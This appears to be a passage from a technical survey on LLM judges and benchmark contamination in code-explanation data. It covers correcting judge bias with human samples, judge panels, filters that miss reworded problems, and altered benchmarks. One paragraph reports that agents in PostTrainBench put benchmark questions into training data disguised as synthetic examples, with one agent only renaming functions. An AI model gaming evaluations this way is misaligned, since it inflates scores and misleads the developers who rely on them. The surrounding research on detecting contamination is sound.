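A ranking is enough to choose between two prompts, two training recipes or two versions of a student, if neither has a closer connection to the judge or a style the judge rates higher. In the LEDEX experiment, for example, GPT-4 and human developers agreed on the order. A developer can't learn from a ranking whether 5% or 20% of a student's explanations are false, or which ones to remove from a training set.

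### Correcting a judge with a human sample

When the actual rate matters, people can check a small random sample and measure how far the judge is off:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose a model judge accepts 92% of 10,000 explanations. People check a random sample of 300 and accept 83%, while the judge accepts 91% of the same 300. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for the full set is 92 + (83 − 91) = 84%.

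The uncertainty in the corrected rate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If the judge wrongly accepted 27 of the 300 explanations and wrongly rejected 3, each wrong acceptance counts as −1, each wrong rejection as +1 and the other 270 as 0. The mean is then −24/300, or −0.08, and the variance is 30/300 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The standard error of the correction is √(0.0936/300), about 1.8 percentage points. The judge's rate on all 10,000 adds very little uncertainty. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the corrected rate is 84%, plus or minus about 3.5 points.

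The 300 human verdicts alone would give 83%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Reducing the margin to 3.5 points without the judge would take more than 400 human verdicts, so using the judge saves some human checking, but not much. If the judge had wrongly accepted 44 and wrongly rejected 20, the corrected rate would be the same, but the margin would be about 5.2 points, wider than with the human verdicts alone.

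Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It gives valid intervals no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the people's verdicts are correct and the sample is random. A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), gives the judge less weight when it often disagrees with people, which avoids most of the loss in the last example.

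The people checking the explanations have to be right, because any false explanation they accept makes the corrected rate too high. Accurate checking takes time. Experts in the study by Maharaj and colleagues initially needed half an hour per check, and at that rate 300 checks would take 150 hours.

Each student also needs its own sample, because a correction worked out on one student's explanations applies to the others only if the judge grades them all equally leniently. Preference leakage is a reason to doubt that it does. With separate samples of this size, the difference between two students has a margin of error of about 5 points. Published comparisons often omit such margins. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

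A smaller correction is possible when people have already labelled similar material. Li and colleagues compared answers from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs with other answers, and found that GPT-4's rate of errors in that model's favour was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but telling GPT-4 to be impartial didn't help.

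### Judges from other families, and panels

Using a judge from a different developer is easy and removes the most obvious connection between judge and teacher. In the preference leakage experiment, the bias was far smaller when the judge was only distantly related to the teacher. But models from different developers may still be related, because many open models have learned from the same few teachers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines panels whose members never grade their own output, cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, as well as their own outputs.

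A panel of judges helps only where their errors differ. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of false explanations. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts 10.4% of them. If instead all three accept the same 15% of false explanations, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts about 16%. Adding more judges that accept the same 15% could not bring this rate below 15%.

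Agreement within the panel can be mistaken for accuracy. In the study by Wang and colleagues, large judges' ratings of code summaries had correlations of up to 0.79 with one another, but none above about 0.26 with people's ratings. Three of the four judging methods ran on GPT-4o, so the judges were hardly independent. The renaming experiments by Shen and colleagues showed that models from different developers can also share mistakes about code, so a mixed panel might well agree, wrongly, that `getJobID` retrieves a job's ID.

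Mixing models works better for writing tests, at least on mathematics and language questions. Yuan and colleagues had several models pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. They then gave more weight to the benchmarks whose results agreed best with those of the combined benchmark. This brought self-bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The weighting uses the combined benchmark in place of a human one, so it can't detect a mistake that most of the models make.

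For explanations, a mixed panel is most useful for finding doubtful cases. If two judges accept an explanation and a third rejects it, a person can check it first. These checks have to be done in addition to the random sample, because an error that every judge misses produces no disagreement.

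## Test problems that reach the training data through generated text

Even a test that people wrote, graded by running code, can mislead if the student has already practised on its problems. This is *contamination*, the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in the training data. Generated text can cause it without anyone copying the test:

1. A public benchmark enters the teacher's training data.
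2. A developer asks the teacher to explain code or to write exercises, as in OSS-Instruct.
3. Some of the output is a benchmark problem in different words, perhaps with different code or in another programming language.
4. The developer trains a student on the output and tests it on the original benchmark.

A language model that writes explanations has almost certainly seen the problems in older benchmarks. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval problems and found each one in at least 43 places. They also gave a commercial model the beginnings of some problems. One beginning asked for a function that takes three numbers and returns true, but left out the condition. The model correctly added that one number must equal the sum of the other two.

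*PostTrainBench* (2026) has AI agents train other models. Some agents put benchmark questions into the training data as "synthetic" examples. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 added `_custom` to the function names in the questions but left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged.

### Why filters miss reworded problems

Most filters look for a run of words, often 10 or 13, that a training example shares with a test problem. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example that such a filter misses. HumanEval asks for a function that "sums numbers from 1 to n". CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, asks for the "summation of all numbers between 1 to n". The two answers amount to this:

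```python
# HumanEval
def sum_to_n(n):
    return sum(range(n + 1))

# CodeAlpaca
def sum_all_nums(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

The two requests share at most three words in a row, "1 to n". A filter that flagged every three-word match would throw out much of the training set. Even a five-word match can be a coincidence. Matton and colleagues point out that "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" need completely different programs.

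Developers still use these filters on generated text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched model-rewritten web pages for 10-word runs from its benchmarks. It flagged at most 0.057% of the documents in any set and called the contamination negligible. But rewriting a page removes the wording that this check looks for.

One alternative is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A search can then find the training examples closest to each test problem, and Yang and colleagues have GPT-4 decide whether each close pair is the same problem. Other tools compare program structure, for example by replacing every name with a placeholder. This detects a copy in which only the names have changed, but the two functions above would still look different.

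Yang and colleagues tested their method on 100 reworded HumanEval problems and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that a method flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Reworded in Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
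| General text embeddings | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

Random pairs rarely resemble each other, so this test was easier than searching real training data, which contains many similar problems that aren't duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) checked a Gemini judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. When the training problem was broader and included the test problem, it missed 16.5% of the pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

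That last rate matters because a search checks many candidates. A judge that wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs has a 99% chance of accepting at least one when it checks a hundred of them. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model recheck every pair that the first model flagged.

They also ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed only 0.57% of the duplicates. Comparing program structure caught 0.21% of them, and a code embedding with a strict threshold caught 0.20%.

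*Membership inference* tests a model's behaviour for signs of contamination, so it doesn't require access to the training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) describes a version for code that outperformed eight earlier methods in most tests and detected problems known to have leaked into StarCoder's training data. Reworded problems are probably harder to detect this way, because the student never saw the original text.

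### How much overlap researchers have found

In 2023, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca and 13 (7.9%) in Evol-Instruct-Code, both generated datasets. They found 26 in a sample of StarCoder's training data, but that sample was 25 times the size of CodeAlpaca, which has 20,000 examples.

These counts don't prove that a teacher model repeated a test problem from memory. Adding the numbers from 1 to n is a standard beginner's exercise, and any model might write it without having seen the test. Matton and colleagues suggest that the number of short, self-contained programming problems is limited, so a large generated set may cover most of them.

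Another case they found is less likely to be a coincidence. HumanEval has a function `x_or_y` that returns `x` if a number is prime and `y` otherwise. The generated set Evol-Instruct contains the same task with a reworded description and a C++ function to complete, but it keeps the original function name and example inputs. The teacher model may have memorized the problem, or someone may have included it in the model's instructions.

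Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the post-training data for the open model Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Their broad definition of a duplicate includes training problems that are more general than the test problem and those that supply the main idea for solving it.

The MBPP result is fairly reliable, since a search limited to the closest match in each dataset still found duplicates for about 90% of the problems. For CodeForces that figure was 28%, so the 75.9% depends much more on the judge's accuracy. The data mixes human and generated text, and these percentages don't show how many of the duplicates a model wrote.

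### What training on reworded problems does

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B on a reworded version of the whole HumanEval test, and its score on the original rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training only on translations into C instead raised the score to 48.2%. Reworded test problems can therefore still inflate scores, but a real training set would rarely contain the entire test.

Matton and colleagues found that adding Evol-Instruct, a generated dataset, to the fine-tuning data of a Cohere model raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written problems, didn't change. Contamination would explain this pattern, but LBPP is also much harder, so the model could have improved at easy problems without solving any more of the LBPP problems.

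A student may benefit from a contaminated teacher even if the training text contains no test problems. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) showed this for multiple-choice tests, using students that learned from the teacher's answer probabilities instead of its text.

Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training a model on some of a benchmark's problems also improves its performance on the rest. They trained Olmo 3 on half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. For one version of the training data, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the problems and wrote new solutions with a comment explaining each line. This is one of the few contamination experiments with generated explanations in the training data, though the scores still measure the code Olmo 3 generates.

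| Training data | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Original problems | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded problems, new commented solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar examples that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on the original problems helped mainly with those problems, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded versions helped less with that half of the problems but seems to have helped with the other half too. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so that 7-point gain could be chance. The 12-point gain on HumanEval is less likely to be chance. Some of it may be ordinary distillation, because a much stronger model wrote the solutions and comments. Training on the same solutions without comments would show how much the explanations contributed.

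The paper's title refers to *shallow generalization*, in which a model improves on a benchmark's unseen problems but not on related benchmarks. The evidence comes mainly from murder mysteries, not code. Training on rewritten versions of half the mysteries raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to 86–88%, while accuracy on a different detective benchmark stayed below 30%. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that second benchmark, so the flat score is weak evidence that the model had learned nothing general.

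In another experiment, duplicates of the mysteries made up 5% of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained without the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues call 5% a realistic share, based on an estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, duplicates of the 257 MBPP test problems they used would make up about a tenth of all training data, unless many examples match several problems. That seems too high for a general training set, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

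### Contamination or ordinary practice

Programming students also learn by solving problems like the ones in their exams. A model that has learned a task from a hundred versions of it is still useful to a developer who needs that task done. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that including every common task in the training data may be a reasonable goal. A benchmark score is then better evidence of how well the model handles familiar tasks than of how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

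Contamination is also hard to define. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) counts generated data as contaminated even if it shares only a pattern of reasoning with a benchmark. By that standard, much good teaching material would count as contamination.

Comparing score gains on two tests can distinguish contamination from ordinary learning. Suppose both tests cover the same skill at the same difficulty, but the training data contains reworded copies of problems from only the first. Ordinary learning should raise both scores by about the same amount, while contamination should raise the first score more.

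*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) makes this comparison for physics. The teacher may have seen the public sources behind two of the paper's three tests, but the third test was private and written by people. Reinforcement learning on generated problems raised the student's scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the two tests with public sources and by 5.7 points on the private one, so contamination probably explains little of the gain.

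For code, the unchanged LBPP score suggests contamination, but the HumanEval gain after training on reworded MBPP problems suggests a more general skill. Neither comparison used a second test that was both new and as difficult as the first.

### New, dated and altered problems

Newly written problems are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that 448 expert-written science questions cost more than $120,000. For LBPP, Matton and colleagues had experienced programmers write problems that a strong model couldn't solve, and reviewers rejected about a third of them. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval and 63% on LBPP, but most or all of that drop could be because the LBPP problems were deliberately difficult. Matton and colleagues also published the problems and expect them to leak into training data eventually.

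*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) has models write new problems instead, which costs less but brings back the risks of model-written tests. It checks for memorisation by hiding part of a problem and asking a model to restore it. This check could miss a model that learned from a reworded version, because the model might not be able to restore the exact text.

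*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems with their release dates and tests each model on those published after its training data ended. GPT-4o scored noticeably lower on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff, which suggests that its training data included earlier ones. Using later problems rules out exact copies, but an older problem with the same solution may still be in the training data. The cutoff also has to cover generated text. If a developer stops collecting web pages in January but has a newer teacher model write exercises in June, problems published in March may still enter the training data through those exercises.

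Benchmarks based on real software have similar trouble. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix reported problems in public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, citing increasing contamination and flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, mostly problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

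Altering an existing test takes less work than writing a new one. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) uses a model to move each problem to a new setting. For example, a problem about splitting a string into words becomes one about processing social media posts. Training Llama 3.2 3B on the original problems raised its chance of solving one of them within three attempts from 35% to 88%. On the altered problems, it fell from 31% to 24%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting, 95% of the sampled problems stayed consistent with the original, compared with 83% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

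However, Chen and colleagues contaminated the model only with the original wording. A teacher's paraphrases already contain the kind of variation this method produces, so a student trained on them might do well on the altered test too.

Results outside programming are also discouraging. Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of altering tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. They measured *resistance*, the share of altered questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the original test. They also measured *fidelity*, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result for both versions. No rewording had significantly higher resistance than the unaltered test on every one of the five benchmarks.

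Sun and colleagues tested new questions that GPT-4 derived from the old ones on two benchmarks, and the new questions had higher resistance on both. On MMLU, one of the two, their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.70, so they partly measured something different from the original questions. Rewording a question can also make its answer key wrong. One version of "At what age can you vote?" added a reference to the United States, and the original answer no longer applied.

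Tests of code understanding can alter a program without changing the output that a model has to predict. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, do this by renaming variables, replacing `5` with `7 - 2` and turning one kind of loop into another. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the original CRUXEval problems roughly tripled its score on them, but almost none of the gain remained after one combination of changes to the problems.

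The alterations also lowered most scores for models that had no such fine-tuning, so a drop alone doesn't prove contamination. DeepSeek V3's score fell from 65.8% to 46.7% when Guan and colleagues rewrote the constants. The second figure covers only the 455 of 800 programs that this change could affect, and those may already have been harder than the rest.

A stronger test for explanations is to change what the code does, as the `// 3` in the `median` example does, because a memorised explanation is then false.
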